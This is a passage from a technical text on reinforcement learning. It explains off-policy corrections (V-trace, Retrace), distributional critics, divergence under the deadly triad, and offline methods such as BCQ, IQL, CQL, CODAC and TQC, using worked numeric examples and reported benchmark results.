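Each step's TD error, now calculated with V, is multiplied by that step's ρ and by the c weights of all earlier steps. For the ratios 3, 3 and 0.2, with c̄ = 1 and ρ̄ = 3, the three TD errors get weights of 3, 3 and 0.2. With c̄ and ρ̄ both at 1, the weights are 1, 1 and 0.2.

The level c̄ affects only the speed of learning and its variance. The level ρ̄ determines which policy's values the critic learns. V-trace converges to the values of a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to

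min(ρ̄μ(a|s), π(a|s))

Suppose the behaviour policy drives fast 10% of the time and the target policy 90% of the time. With ρ̄ = 1, both actions get 0.1 in this formula, so the critic learns the value of driving fast 50% of the time. With ρ̄ = 3, it learns the value of driving fast 75% of the time, and with ρ̄ = 9, it learns the target policy's own value. As ρ̄ approaches zero, it learns the behaviour policy's value. This bias remains however long training lasts, unlike Retrace's.

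The convergence proof assumes that the values are stored in a table, every state is visited infinitely often, the step sizes are suitable, and the policies overlap enough to keep the average ρ above some positive minimum.

Espeholt and colleagues tested V-trace on five simulated 3D tasks. They also ran versions in which half of each training batch came from a replay buffer, to widen the gap between the policies. On all five tasks, replay raised V-trace's score and lowered the uncorrected method's. With replay, V-trace scored 250.8 on a maze exploration task, a simpler method that weighted only the actor's updates scored 204.8, and the uncorrected method scored 85.0. The simpler method scored higher than V-trace on a different navigation task, 54.7 to 47.1. Each score averages the best three of 24 settings. The researchers tried ρ̄ values of 1, 10 and 100, and 1 worked best, so reducing variance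 helped more than the permanent bias hurt, at least for policies this close together.

### Correcting whole return distributions

A distributional critic must apply the weights to probabilities, not to returns. If a recorded return of 10 has a weight of 0.2, it should add a fifth as much probability at 10 as it would with a weight of 1. Multiplying the return by the weight would give a return of 2, which never occurred.

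Gruslys, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *The Reactor*, extended Retrace to distributions by rewriting its target as a mixture of one-step, two-step and longer targets. In the coin-tossing example, call the favoured action A and the other B. The weights in the mixture depend on which action the record contains at the next state:

| Recorded next action | One-step target using A | One-step target using B | All longer targets |
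| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The target probabilities computed from a single record add up to 1, but some of them can be negative. Averaged over records, none are negative. Reactor's critic uses fixed atoms and a cross-entropy loss, as C51 does. That loss is linear in the target probabilities, so the negative values cancel on average and the gradient is unbiased.

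The quantile regression loss isn't properly defined for negative probabilities. *The Nature of Temporal Difference Errors in Multi-step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) derives an unbiased estimate of the loss's gradient and uses it to add Retrace to QR-DQN, which improved results on 57 Atari games. The paper also proves that distributional Retrace converges to the target policy's return distributions when updates are exact and the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action the target policy might take.

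A distributional TD error can't be carried back to an earlier state the way a scalar one can. Suppose the critic predicts a guaranteed return of 4 from the second state, and the next transition gives a target of 6. The scalar error is 2, which raises the first state's target by 1.8 when γ = 0.9, whatever the first reward was.

The distributional error moves probability from 4 to 6. If the first reward was 1, the one-step target for the first state puts all its probability at 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the correction should move it to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. A correction that ignores the first reward removes probability from 3.6, where there is none, and adds it at 5.4. The result has a probability of 1 at 4.6, −1 at 3.6 and 1 at 5.4. Its mean is correct, at 6.4, but it isn't a probability distribution because one of its probabilities is negative.

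The program must therefore track the rewards along the path. Tang and colleagues tested the version that ignores them on a problem with one state, one action, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.5, where the return is always 2. It did not converge to the right distribution from any of ten random starting guesses.

The distributional critic improved Reactor's scores modestly. On 57 Atari games, Reactor's median score was 1.87 times the human level, versus 1.80 with an ordinary critic. When test games began from positions reached by human players, the scores were 1.65 with the distributional critic and 1.51 with the ordinary one. The larger gap might mean that the distributional critic works better in unfamiliar positions, but Gruslys and colleagues used only one random seed.

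### Fitting a distribution to a fixed dataset

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation*, go back to one-step targets to estimate a fixed target policy's return distribution from offline data. Their method alternates between building a target distribution for every recorded transition, using the target policy's next action, and fitting the critic to all of these targets.

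For the critic to converge, its final error must be measured by a distance that shrinks with each exact Bellman update. Its training loss, averaged over single samples, must be lowest at the correct distribution. A low training loss must also provably imply a small final error.

Total variation distance fails as a training loss in the same way as the Wasserstein distance. On the corridor's wet patch, a critic trained with it learns that the robot never falls. In Atari tests of nine methods, total variation had an average rank between 8.1 and 8.6, where 9 is worst. The Kullback–Leibler loss, which gives the same fit as cross-entropy, averaged between 1.8 and 3.0, and IQN averaged between 7.0 and 8.3.

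The Kullback–Leibler loss ranked first in all four combinations of data coverage (strong or weak) and reward type. These ranks are only relative, so the best method under weak coverage could still be badly wrong.

### What reweighting cannot supply

All these weights multiply recorded outcomes, so they cannot correct the value of an action that is missing from the data. In the machine example, the operators never tried full speed, which the critic values at 18 when it is worth 2. The best recorded speed is worth 10. Suppose the target policy always chooses full speed. Every recorded action then has a ratio of 0, so Retrace cuts the return immediately and uses the one-step target, 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. V-trace gives every update a weight of 0, so the critic does not change.

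If the target policy chooses full speed half the time and the best recorded speed otherwise, the two estimates average 14 and the one-step target is 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6. Retrace starts from 13.6. If the operator then ran the machine at the best recorded speed, the next TD error is 13.6 − 10 = 3.6, which raises Retrace's target further. V-trace drops full speed from the policy it evaluates, because μ is 0 there, and converges to 10. That value is correct for the recorded speed but too high for the target policy, which will soon jam the machine.

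The weights aren't a reliable sign of such gaps either. If the target policy takes an action often and the behaviour policy takes it rarely, the action has a large ratio, which stands out if the action appears in the data. But a rare action may be missing by chance, and the ratios of the other actions then look normal. No setting of λ, ρ̄ or c̄ fixes this, so the builder has to gather the missing data or keep the policy away from actions the data doesn't cover.

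### Why off-policy updates can diverge

Good coverage and correct weights still don't guarantee that a critic will converge. Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad, because together they can make estimates grow without limit. Function approximation means computing values from a formula with shared parameters, such as a neural network, instead of storing them in a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that this growth can happen even in a small problem with a linear critic, as Baird showed in 1995.

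Consider an example with two states, A and B, where every reward is 0, so the correct values are 0. The critic has one parameter, w, and estimates V(A) = w and V(B) = 2w. In either state, the agent can go to A or B. The behaviour policy chooses each with equal probability, while the target policy always chooses B. Going to B therefore has an importance weight of 2 and going to A a weight of 0, so the weights average 1 under the behaviour policy.

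With γ = 0.9, the one-step target for either state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. This is 0.8w above the estimate for A, so updates there move w away from 0, and 0.2w below the estimate for B, so updates there move w toward 0. The estimate for B changes twice as fast as w, which doubles the effect of the update in B. With a step size of 0.1, an average update in A multiplies w by 1.08 and one in B multiplies it by 0.96.

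The behaviour policy visits both states equally often, so each pair of updates multiplies w by about 1.037. After 100 pairs, w is 37 times as large. Under the target policy, the agent would spend nearly all its time in B, and w would shrink towards 0. The estimate diverges because B appears too rarely in the data compared with how often the target policy would visit it. This happens even though the data cover both actions, the importance weights are correct, the target contains no maximum over actions, and w = 0 would represent the true values exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) similarly notes that an off-policy agent may too rarely update the values it bootstraps from.

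*Reinforcement Learning* traces such failures to the fact that bootstrapping methods don't usually minimise any fixed objective. When the data come from the target policy, a linear critic provably converges. For off-policy evaluation, *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names two main remedies. Gradient TD changes the update so that it follows the gradient of an objective. Emphatic TD changes how much each state counts, which in the example would mean giving more weight to B. The proofs that Retrace and V-trace converge when learning from samples assume that values are stored in a table, so they don't rule out divergence in a neural critic.

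### Critics that take the policy as input

In an actor-critic method, the target policy also changes during training, so the critic is always learning the values of a policy that is about to be replaced. A functional critic, written Q(s, a, π), takes a description of the policy as an extra input, so it can use what it learned about earlier policies to predict the value of the next one.

Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics Are Essential for Actor-Critic*, prove that an algorithm with a functional critic and a target network converges, even if the behaviour policy changes and doesn't cover every action. They report that the only earlier convergent off-policy actor-critic method combined gradient TD with emphatic TD, which made it computationally demanding and sensitive to its settings.

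One off-policy actor-critic algorithm uses two checks to control how far it relies on the critic. The first measures whether the behaviour policy's data cover the features that matter for evaluating the target policy. The second limits how far the actor can move before the critic needs to be evaluated again. The algorithm's guarantee therefore depends on adequate coverage of those features, which is a weaker requirement than full coverage of actions.

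The proof covers linear critics. Bai and colleagues also tested a neural version on a few simulated control tasks, in experiments they call preliminary. It performed at least as well as leading methods, even though it didn't use common safeguards such as taking the lower of two critics' estimates. A functional critic also has a new kind of unfamiliar input, because the actor can become a policy unlike any the critic was trained on.

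### Gathering data from the next policy

Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, address the missing data directly. Their starting point is a bound on how much a policy update changes the expected return:

(A − ε)/(1 − γ) ≤ change in return ≤ (A + ε)/(1 − γ)

Suppose the critic predicts an average advantage per step of A for the new policy, and its average error on the states and actions that policy will visit is ε. With γ = 0.99, A = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the return will rise by between 3 and 7. If ε is 0.08, the return could fall by as much as 3 or rise by as much as 13. A low error on the old policy's states doesn't guarantee an improvement, because ε may still be large.

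Methods usually keep each policy update small so that the new policy visits much the same states as the old one. A classic version mixes some of the greedy policy into the old policy at each update, but when γ = 0.99 its theoretical guarantee covers a mixture with only about 0.25 per cent of the greedy policy. Practical methods take much larger steps and give up the guarantee.

Sandhu and Parr instead hold the target policy fixed while a separate behaviour policy shifts towards actions the critic rates highly and gathers data. They update the target policy only when the critic's estimates have nearly stopped changing, or after a maximum number of rounds. In a small grid world with four rooms, ordinary PPO's performance collapsed around iteration 80. Its critic had overestimated rarely visited areas, which made the policy there worse. The agent then avoided those areas, so it collected little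 data to correct the critic. Their method reached the optimal policy in the grid world, and it matched or beat PPO on Atari games and continuous control tasks.

An estimate can be stable and still wrong, like the machine critic's steady 17.2. The method also depends on new data, so it would reveal the problem with full speed only after the machine had been run that fast and jammed.

### Long tasks

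Park argued in *RL without TD learning* (December 2025) that nobody had yet found an off-policy method that scales well to complex, long tasks. He attributed this mainly to bootstrapping errors, which accumulate over the whole task. In a task with 3,000 steps, information from the end passes through 3,000 one-step updates to reach the start. Ten-step targets cut this to 300, but longer returns have more variance and reflect more of the behaviour policy's poor choices. The builder has to tune the length for each task.

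Park's alternative, Transitive RL, splits a route at an intermediate state and combines the values of the two halves:

V(s, g) = max V(s, w)V(w, g)

V(s, g) is the discounted value of reaching goal g from state s. The update multiplies V(s, w) by V(w, g) and takes the maximum over intermediate states w. If each half of a route takes 4 steps and γ = 0.9, the value of the whole route is 0.9⁴ × 0.9⁴ = 0.9⁸. Repeated halving breaks a 3,000-step route into single steps in about 12 levels. The practical version considers only intermediate states from the same recorded route and replaces the maximum with a softer expectile loss, which limits overestimation.

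Transitive RL did best on most of the hardest maze and puzzle tasks in OGBench, with very large datasets. It also matched the best multi-step target for each task without requiring anyone to choose the number of steps. So far it works only for reaching goals, and extending it to ordinary rewards is an open problem. The method also assumes that actions have predictable results. If the robot had crossed the corridor's wet patch even once, it would treat that route as reliable, no matter how often the robot had fallen there.

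## Preventing overestimates where data are thin or missing

In the machine example, the training target is 17.2 when it should be 10, because the critic assigns the untried full speed a value of 18. A builder can keep full speed out of the target, lower its value during training, or discard the critic's highest predictions before they enter the target. If full speed never enters the target, errors in its value can't distort the target. Lowering the value works once it falls below 10, because the maximum then selects the recorded speed. Discarding high predictions mainly corrects random errors, which the maximum turns into overestimates even when every action has plenty of data.

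### Choosing only among recorded actions

The simplest rule restricts the maximum in the Q-learning target to actions recorded in the next state. The machine's target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for values stored in a table, this batch-constrained rule finds the best policy that stays within the recorded transitions. From any state in the data, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same result in a given state, so one record of it is enough. It also assumes that the records don't break off before an episode ends.

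Continuous actions almost never recur exactly, so the neural version, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), chooses among actions similar to the recorded ones. A generative network trained on the recorded actions proposes several candidates for each state, another network adjusts each candidate within a small range, and the critic picks the one with the highest value. BCQ copies the behaviour policy if it uses one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if the number of candidates and the size of the adjustments are unlimited.

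Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on four kinds of fixed dataset from simulated robots. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on all four, and its value estimates stayed stable. It did much better than the expert behind one dataset of 100,000 transitions, which chose a random action 30 per cent of the time and added noise to its other actions. On data from an expert without this noise, simply copying the expert's actions worked best.

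The protection against overestimates depends on which actions the generative network produces. If it generates an action that is not in the dataset, and the critic estimates too high a value for that action, the critic will tend to select it.

### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) does without proposals. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains its critic only on actions in the dataset, yet still learns the value of doing better than the average recorded action. It uses two networks, Q(s, a) for actions and V(s) for states. V learns from the gap u = Q(s, a) − V(s) on recorded actions, with the loss

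τu² if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)u² if u < 0.

The value of V that minimises this loss is an expectile. Suppose the data for a state contain two actions equally often, with Q-values of 2 and 10. With τ = 0.9, the upward pull from 10 balances the downward pull from 2 when

0.9 × (10 − V) = 0.1 × (V − 2)

which gives V = 9.2. The mean is 6, which is also the result for τ = 0.5. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 10, the highest value among the recorded actions.

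The expectile also depends on how often each action occurs. If the better action accounts for only one record in ten, the expectile at τ = 0.9 falls from 9.2 to 6. IQL therefore gives less weight to a good action that is rare in the data, whereas a strict maximum over recorded actions would use its full value.

Training then fits Q to the target r + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error. This target doesn't include a next action, so computing it doesn't require the critic's value estimate for full speed.

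IQL's separate Q network averages over chance outcomes before V takes an expectile across actions. V therefore leans toward the better actions, but a lucky outcome doesn't make an action look better than it is. Suppose one action is a gamble that returns 0 or 16 with equal chance, and another always returns 10. Q is trained with squared error, so it learns the gamble's average return, 8. If the gamble is the only recorded action in some state, V there is also 8. A 0.9 expectile taken directly over the recorded returns would be 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, and an agent would wrongly prefer the gamble to the sure 10.

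The averaging works only with enough data. If the dataset contains a single attempt at the gamble and its reward was 16, Q can fit that record exactly and value the gamble at 16. In continuous problems, IQL relies on the network to average over similar state-action pairs instead of memorising each result.

The last step trains a policy to copy recorded actions, giving each a weight of

exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

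With V = 9.2 and β = 1, the action worth 10 gets about 3,000 times the weight of the action worth 2. At β = 0, all recorded actions count equally and the policy imitates the behaviour policy. The builder can't skip this step and take the action with the highest Q-value, because IQL never corrects the Q network's estimate for full speed, which may still be 18. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) mentions an alternative that trains the policy in the style of DDPG, with a term that keeps it near the recorded actions. This trains the policy to choose actions that the critic rates highly, which may not be in the data, so the critic's errors outside the data matter again.

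Even a policy trained by weighted copying can produce an action that isn't in the data. If some drivers passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that can represent only one preferred direction may aim for the middle.

### How high to set the expectile

A high τ brings V closer to the value of the best recorded action but also makes it more sensitive to errors. In the earlier example, two actions are each worth 10, and each estimate is either 3 too high or 3 too low. The maximum averages 11.5, while the expectile averages 11.2 at τ = 0.9 and 10.6 at τ = 0.7, so IQL reduces the overestimate without removing it.

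*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends an expectile of 0.7 to balance using the best observed actions against resisting noise, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the same value as the default in its example code. In an ablation in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high expectile reduced IQL's total return by 16.2 per cent and, separately, leaving out reward normalisation reduced it by 17.2 per cent. A comparison between IQL and another method can therefore easily depend on such details.

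### Lowering values outside the data

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lets the policy consider any action but penalises high values for actions the data don't support. It adds this penalty to the critic's ordinary loss:

α(E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_μ[Q(s, a)])

The penalty is the average estimated value of actions chosen by the current policy π minus the average for actions chosen by the behaviour policy μ. Minimising it lowers the estimates for actions that π takes more often than μ does, and raises them for actions that π takes less often. The constant α sets the penalty's strength.

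With values in a table, each update gives the ordinary target minus α(π/μ − 1). Suppose α = 1 and there are two actions:

| Action | Behaviour policy | Current policy | Change in the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.44 |
| Rare | 0.1 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Average under the current policy | | | −1.78 |

The average falls even though one of the two values rises. According to *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, CQL guarantees only that the critic's estimate of the policy's value is no higher than the true value, provided the policy changes slowly between updates. The Q-value of an individual action can still be too high, as it is for the common action in the table.

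CQL can rank actions correctly even when its value estimates are wrong. In the machine example, the policy prefers full speed, which no operator used, so the penalty pushes down the estimated value of full speed from 18. Once the estimate drops below 10, a greedy policy switches to the recorded speed and the penalty on full speed stops. The critic might end up valuing full speed at 9.9, still far above its true value of 2, but the machine doesn't jam.

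The penalty depends on how often each policy takes an action, not on whether the estimate for that action is wrong, so it would be the same for full speed even if full speed were really worth 15.

### A penalty on every quantile

*Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) extends the penalty to a distributional critic. Its method, CODAC, learns the quantiles of the return with the quantile Huber loss. The penalty averages over random quantile levels and compares the predictions for recorded actions with a soft maximum of the predictions for all actions, which mostly reflects the highest ones.

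In the version they analyse, every quantile for a given action moves by the same amount. For the rare action in the table, with α = 1, one update lowers each quantile by 2, so a return equally likely to be 1 or 10 becomes equally likely to be −1 or 8. The distribution moves down without getting wider, so its width still doesn't show that data are scarce.

Ma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every predicted quantile is at or below the true quantile, for all actions in all recorded states. The predicted average return and the predicted average of the worst tenth of returns are then also at or below their true values. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, with separate predictions for each instead of a neural network, and every action must occur at least once in every recorded state. The return distribution must also be smooth, with a density of at least ζ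 throughout its range. This excludes returns with only two possible values, such as those in the corridor with the wet patch.

The penalty must be large enough to cover the sampling error, which the proof bounds by

Δ = (1/ζ)√((5S/n) log(4SA/δ))

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of records for the pair and δ is the allowed chance of failure. A density of at least ζ across the whole range means that 1/ζ is no smaller than the width of that range. With 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, keeping Δ to a tenth of the range takes more than 500,000 records for each pair. The theorem supports the design of the penalty, but it gives no useful numerical guarantee for a dataset of ordinary size.

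It also excludes full speed, the case that most needs protection. Ma and colleagues suggest assigning a very low probability to actions missing from the data, but n would still be 0 for those actions, so Δ would be infinite.

### What CODAC's experiments show

In one test, a simulated point has to reach a goal quickly, but a region on the way carries a small chance of a large penalty. The data came from the replay buffer of an agent that maximised its average return and often crossed the region. Ma and colleagues trained one version of CODAC to maximise the mean return and another to maximise the average of the worst tenth of returns. The table gives results over 100 test episodes, averaged over five random seeds.

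| Agent | Mean return | Average of worst tenth | Steps in the risky region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CODAC, worst tenth | −6.05 | −14.73 | 0 |
| CODAC, mean | −8.60 | −51.96 | 108.3 |
| CQL | −7.51 | −43.44 | 93.4 |
| Agent that gathered the data | −7.69 | −49.9 | 94 |

Both versions of CODAC use a conservative distributional critic, but only the version that maximises the average of the worst tenth of returns avoids the dangerous region. Pessimism about missing data doesn't by itself make an agent avoid gambles. Similarly, with a four-legged robot, that version spent 348 steps in the dangerous region, compared with 936 for the other.

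Ma and colleagues also used D4RL, a benchmark of fixed datasets for simulated robots. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. A "medium" dataset comes from a partly trained agent, a "mixed" dataset is that agent's replay buffer, and a "medium-expert" dataset combines medium and expert data. The table below includes ORAAC, which pairs a distributional critic with a policy that imitates recorded actions.

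| Dataset | BCQ | CQL | ORAAC | CODAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 110.9 | 111.0 | 18.2 | 112.0 |
| Hopper, mixed | 33.1 | 48.6 | 16.3 | 100.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 15.0 | 26.7 | 28 | 33.2 |
| Cheetah, mixed | 38.2 | 46.2 | 30.0 | 44.1 |
| Cheetah, random | 2.2 | 35.4 | 13.5 | 34.6 |

In these rows, CODAC's largest gain over CQL is on one dataset, and it scores slightly lower than CQL on two others. The BCQ and CQL scores come from earlier publications, so differences in training or tuning could explain some of the gaps.

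In an ablation on medium-expert data, removing the penalty lowered CODAC's score from 111.9 to 25.8 on the hopper and from 111.3 to 5.9 on the walker. Both versions predicted a return distribution, so this is strong evidence that a distributional critic needs separate protection against overestimates when it learns from a fixed dataset.

The researchers also compared the critics' predictions with the returns from running the trained policies. On the walker's mixed data, ORAAC's critic predicted about 770,000 when the actual return was 118, so imitation hadn't kept its estimates under control. CODAC's critic predicted 97.6 on the same data, where the actual return was 127.1. On medium-expert data, CODAC's critic predicted 39.7 for a policy that obtained 370, which shows that a critic can train a good policy and still be useless for predicting its return.

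### Penalising unfamiliar states

CQL and CODAC compare actions within recorded states, so they don't directly lower the value of states missing from the data, which a policy may reach after deployment. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) adds a second penalty to CQL that lowers values in states that look unfamiliar and raises them in recorded states. This encourages the policy to stay near the data or return to it. The method measures unfamiliarity by how much several learned models of the environment disagree.

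In a maze experiment, the training data consisted of about 1,000 expert trajectories from one starting point to one goal, but the test episodes started at random points. The PessORL method did better than CQL and the other baselines in both mazes. On 24 D4RL datasets covering robot movement and a simulated hand, its average score was higher than CQL's on 22, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On the hopper's medium dataset, PessORL scored 76.4 and CQL scored 63.0.

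According to the method's theory, a sufficiently strong state penalty makes the average value lower in unfamiliar states than in recorded ones. But the penalty also raises values in recorded states, so it must stay small relative to the action penalty for the critic to give a lower bound on the true value. The allowed ratio of state penalty to action penalty shrinks to zero if the policy matches the behaviour policy in even one state. For states outside the data, the lower bound also assumes exact knowledge of rewards and transitions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no such bound is possible for those states when the critic learns only from samples.

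### The lower of two critics

Some methods correct overestimates without identifying unfamiliar states or actions. TD3 and SAC train two critics and use the lower estimate in the target. If an action is worth 10 and each critic is independently equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low, the lower estimate averages 8.5. This downward bias counteracts the upward bias from maximising over actions.

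How well the two biases cancel depends on the problem. With two such actions, the maximum of the lower estimates averages 9.6, close to the correct value of 10. With ten actions, it averages 12.7. Adding critics lowers the result, but only in discrete steps, because the number of critics must be whole. And if both critics extrapolate the same trend and value full speed at 18, the minimum is also 18.

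### Truncated quantile critics

Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, allow finer adjustment. Their method, TQC, trains several quantile critics, pools all their predicted values (atoms) for the next state and action, and drops the highest. Suppose two critics predict these atoms:

{2, 4, 6, 8, 20} and {1, 3, 5, 7, 9}

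Suppose two critics each predict five equally weighted atoms, with means of 8 and 5. The minimum rule would use 5. Pooling all ten atoms gives a mean of 6.5. Dropping the two highest atoms, 20 and 9, lowers the pooled mean to 4.5, while dropping only the 20 lowers it to 5.

Pooling the atoms before dropping any matters when one critic predicts much higher values than the others. If the first critic's 8 were 18, TQC would drop that critic's 20 and 18. Dropping each critic's top atom separately would leave the 18 in the target.

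Every critic then learns from the remaining atoms, each multiplied by γ and added to the reward. The actor uses the untrimmed predictions because they already reflect the trimming of later returns, and trimming them again would apply the correction twice.

Kuznetsov and colleagues compared TQC with SAC and TD3 on five simulated robots, with new data arriving throughout training. TQC used five critics with 25 atoms each. The table gives average returns in thousands over ten seeds, with the number of atoms that worked best for each robot.

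| Robot | SAC | TD3 | TQC | Atoms dropped per critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 2.86 | 3.31 | 3.71 | 5 |
| Cheetah | 12.41 | 15.12 | 18.09 | 0 |
| Walker | 5.76 | 5.11 | 7.03 | 2 |
| Ant | 6.16 | 5.68 | 8.01 | 2 |
| Humanoid | 7.76 | 5.40 | 9.54 | 2 |

TQC had the highest average on all five tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the hopper. TQC dropped no atoms on the cheetah, so its advantage there must come from the other changes, such as the larger network, the quantile loss or the additional critics.

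In ablations on the humanoid and walker, enlarging SAC's critics didn't reliably help, but switching to quantile critics improved performance on both robots, especially the humanoid. Trimming made the walker's results more stable and appeared to reduce the variation between humanoid runs. Pooling before trimming worked best on the humanoid, while trimming each critic first seemed better on the walker. Adding critics helped on both, with little gain beyond three. These comparisons used only four seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

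The extra critics make training slower. On the humanoid, 1,000 steps took 36.8 seconds with five critics, compared with 10.7 seconds for SAC. Using more than 15 atoms per critic made little difference, as long as the share of atoms dropped stayed about the same.

### Choosing how much to trim

Dropping two or three atoms per critic worked best in the ablation that varied this number. But the best number ranged from zero to five across the robots, and finding it takes repeated training runs. In *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning*, Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues (2021) adjust the number during a single run by comparing the critic's predictions with discounted rewards from recent episodes. If the predictions are too high on average, the program drops one more atom, and if they are too low, it drops one fewer.

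The comparison needs to cover many real rewards. With only one, it checks the critic against its own prediction one step later. In the machine example, it would compare 17.2 with 1 + 0.9 × 18, which is also 17.2, and show no error. The researchers normally use 500 rewards. In their tests, using a single reward failed to control the bias.

The automatic version always did better than the average fixed setting and about as well as the second-best. The researchers applied the method to two other algorithms that limit overestimation. On one task for each, the automatic version brought the average bias closer to zero but scored worse than several fixed settings with more bias. A correction that is the same in every state can balance overestimates in some states against underestimates in others, and the average bias is then a poor measure of how well the critic ranks actions. The method also needs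 fresh episodes from the current policy, which a fixed dataset can't provide.

### When a wide spread is not an error

TQC's trimming lowers a prediction more when its spread is wider. This helps if wide predictions tend to be overestimates, but a wide spread can also describe chance accurately, and an overestimate can have a narrow spread. Suppose thousands of records show that an action returns 0 or 20 with equal probability. Four quantiles would be {0, 0, 20, 20}, with the correct mean of 10, and dropping the top one would lower the mean to 6.7. For full speed, which is untried and worth only 2, a critic might predict {17.5, 18, 18, 18.5}. Dropping the top value would lower that mean only from 18 to 17.8.

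TQC pools atoms from several critics, so their spread reflects both chance variation in returns and disagreement between the critics. Disagreement is better evidence of missing data, but TQC doesn't separate the two. Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) note that little is known about how chance variation in returns relates to overestimation. Their experiments show that trimming can improve online control, but not that a critic's predicted spread identifies its errors.

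In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020) use predicted spread differently, to limit overestimation with a single critic. They argue that learning a return distribution adjusts how far each update moves the estimated mean. For a normal distribution with mean Q and standard deviation σ, the loss moves the mean in proportion to (y − Q)/σ², where y is the target. If Q is 10 and an inflated target is 17.2, this quantity is 7.2 when σ = 1 but only 0.8 when σ = 3. A wide prediction therefore slows the propagation of errors through bootstrapping, and online learning may correct the target in the meantime. With a fixed dataset, the target stays at 17.2 and the mean eventually reaches it. The predicted spread also narrows as the critic fits this constant target, which makes the updates larger again.

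### What pessimism costs

CQL's penalty guards against overestimates, but it can also make a good action look bad if that action is rare in the data. If CQL's policy always takes one action, and the behaviour policy takes that action with probability p, each update lowers the policy's estimated value by α(1/p − 1), where α is the penalty weight. With α = 1, the reduction is 0.11 when p = 0.9 and 9 when p = 0.1. The penalty is largest when a good policy differs most from the behaviour policy, which is also when offline learning can improve most on imitation.

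*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested CQL on mixtures of random and expert data for two simulated robots. CQL's scores fell as the share of random data rose. The formula predicts this, but a larger random share can also mean fewer expert examples, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

Excess pessimism can also keep a method from making full use of good data. On four of the eight D4RL locomotion datasets with expert trajectories, PessORL scored below behavior cloning, which simply copies the actions in the data. On the cheetah expert data, behavior cloning scored 94.2, CQL 80.2 and PessORL 71.3. Li and colleagues attribute such results to overly conservative value estimates.

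The builder has to choose the strength of the penalty, usually by testing trained policies in the environment, which undermines the purpose of offline learning. Ma and colleagues selected CODAC's settings this way, but such testing isn't an option in medicine.

Pessimism causes another problem once an agent starts gathering its own data. Unlike an overestimate, an underestimate keeps the agent from trying the action, so the critic may never get the data that would correct it. Kuznetsov and colleagues (2021) cite this reduced exploration as a known drawback of taking the minimum of two critics.

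A policy can also get worse when it moves from offline to online training. Suppose a conservative critic values the machine's best recorded speed at 6 when its true value is 10, and a slower speed at 5 when its true value is 7. The ranking is right, so the offline policy works well. If a few online trials correct the slower speed's estimate first, it rises to 7, above the better speed's 6, and the agent abandons the better speed until training corrects that estimate too. But keeping the penalty during online training continues to discourage new actions until the agent has tried them often enough.

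Dropping all pessimism at the start of online training is also risky. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* warns that value estimates can be inaccurate for unfamiliar state-action pairs. Soffair and Katz reported gains in 2026 from penalising critic disagreement, which suggests that some pessimism can remain useful online, but they didn't test the switch from a fixed dataset to online training.

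## Recognising states the critic has not learned

To detect states unlike anything in the agent's data, many methods train several critics separately, as an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that they have not learned the state's value. Penalties on untried actions can't detect such states once the policy is in use, because they apply only during training. The width of a predicted return distribution isn't a reliable signal either, since it can be narrow where data are missing.

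### Return spread and disagreement

When five distributional critics evaluate the same action, averaging their predictions quantile by quantile gives a single distribution, whose variance measures the return spread. The variance of the five predicted means measures how much the critics disagree.

| Means of the five critics | Each critic's prediction | Return spread | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
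| 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9, 10.2 | 10 above or below its mean, with equal chance | 100 | 0.02 |
| 2, 14, 9, −3, 18 | 0.5 above or below its mean, with equal chance | 0.25 | 58.8 |

In the first row, all five critics have learned the same wide spread of returns, and more data would not narrow it because the return itself is random. In the second, each critic predicts a nearly certain return, but the predictions range from −3 to 18, so most of them must be wrong. Anyone who saw only one critic from each row would think the second was more reliable.

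### Random prior networks

Disagreement among critics is informative only if something makes them differ where data are missing. Different starting weights help, and so does resampling, which gives each critic its own random sample of the data. These may not be enough, for instance if every recorded reward is 0, because all the critics may then learn to predict 0 everywhere, including in states missing from the data.

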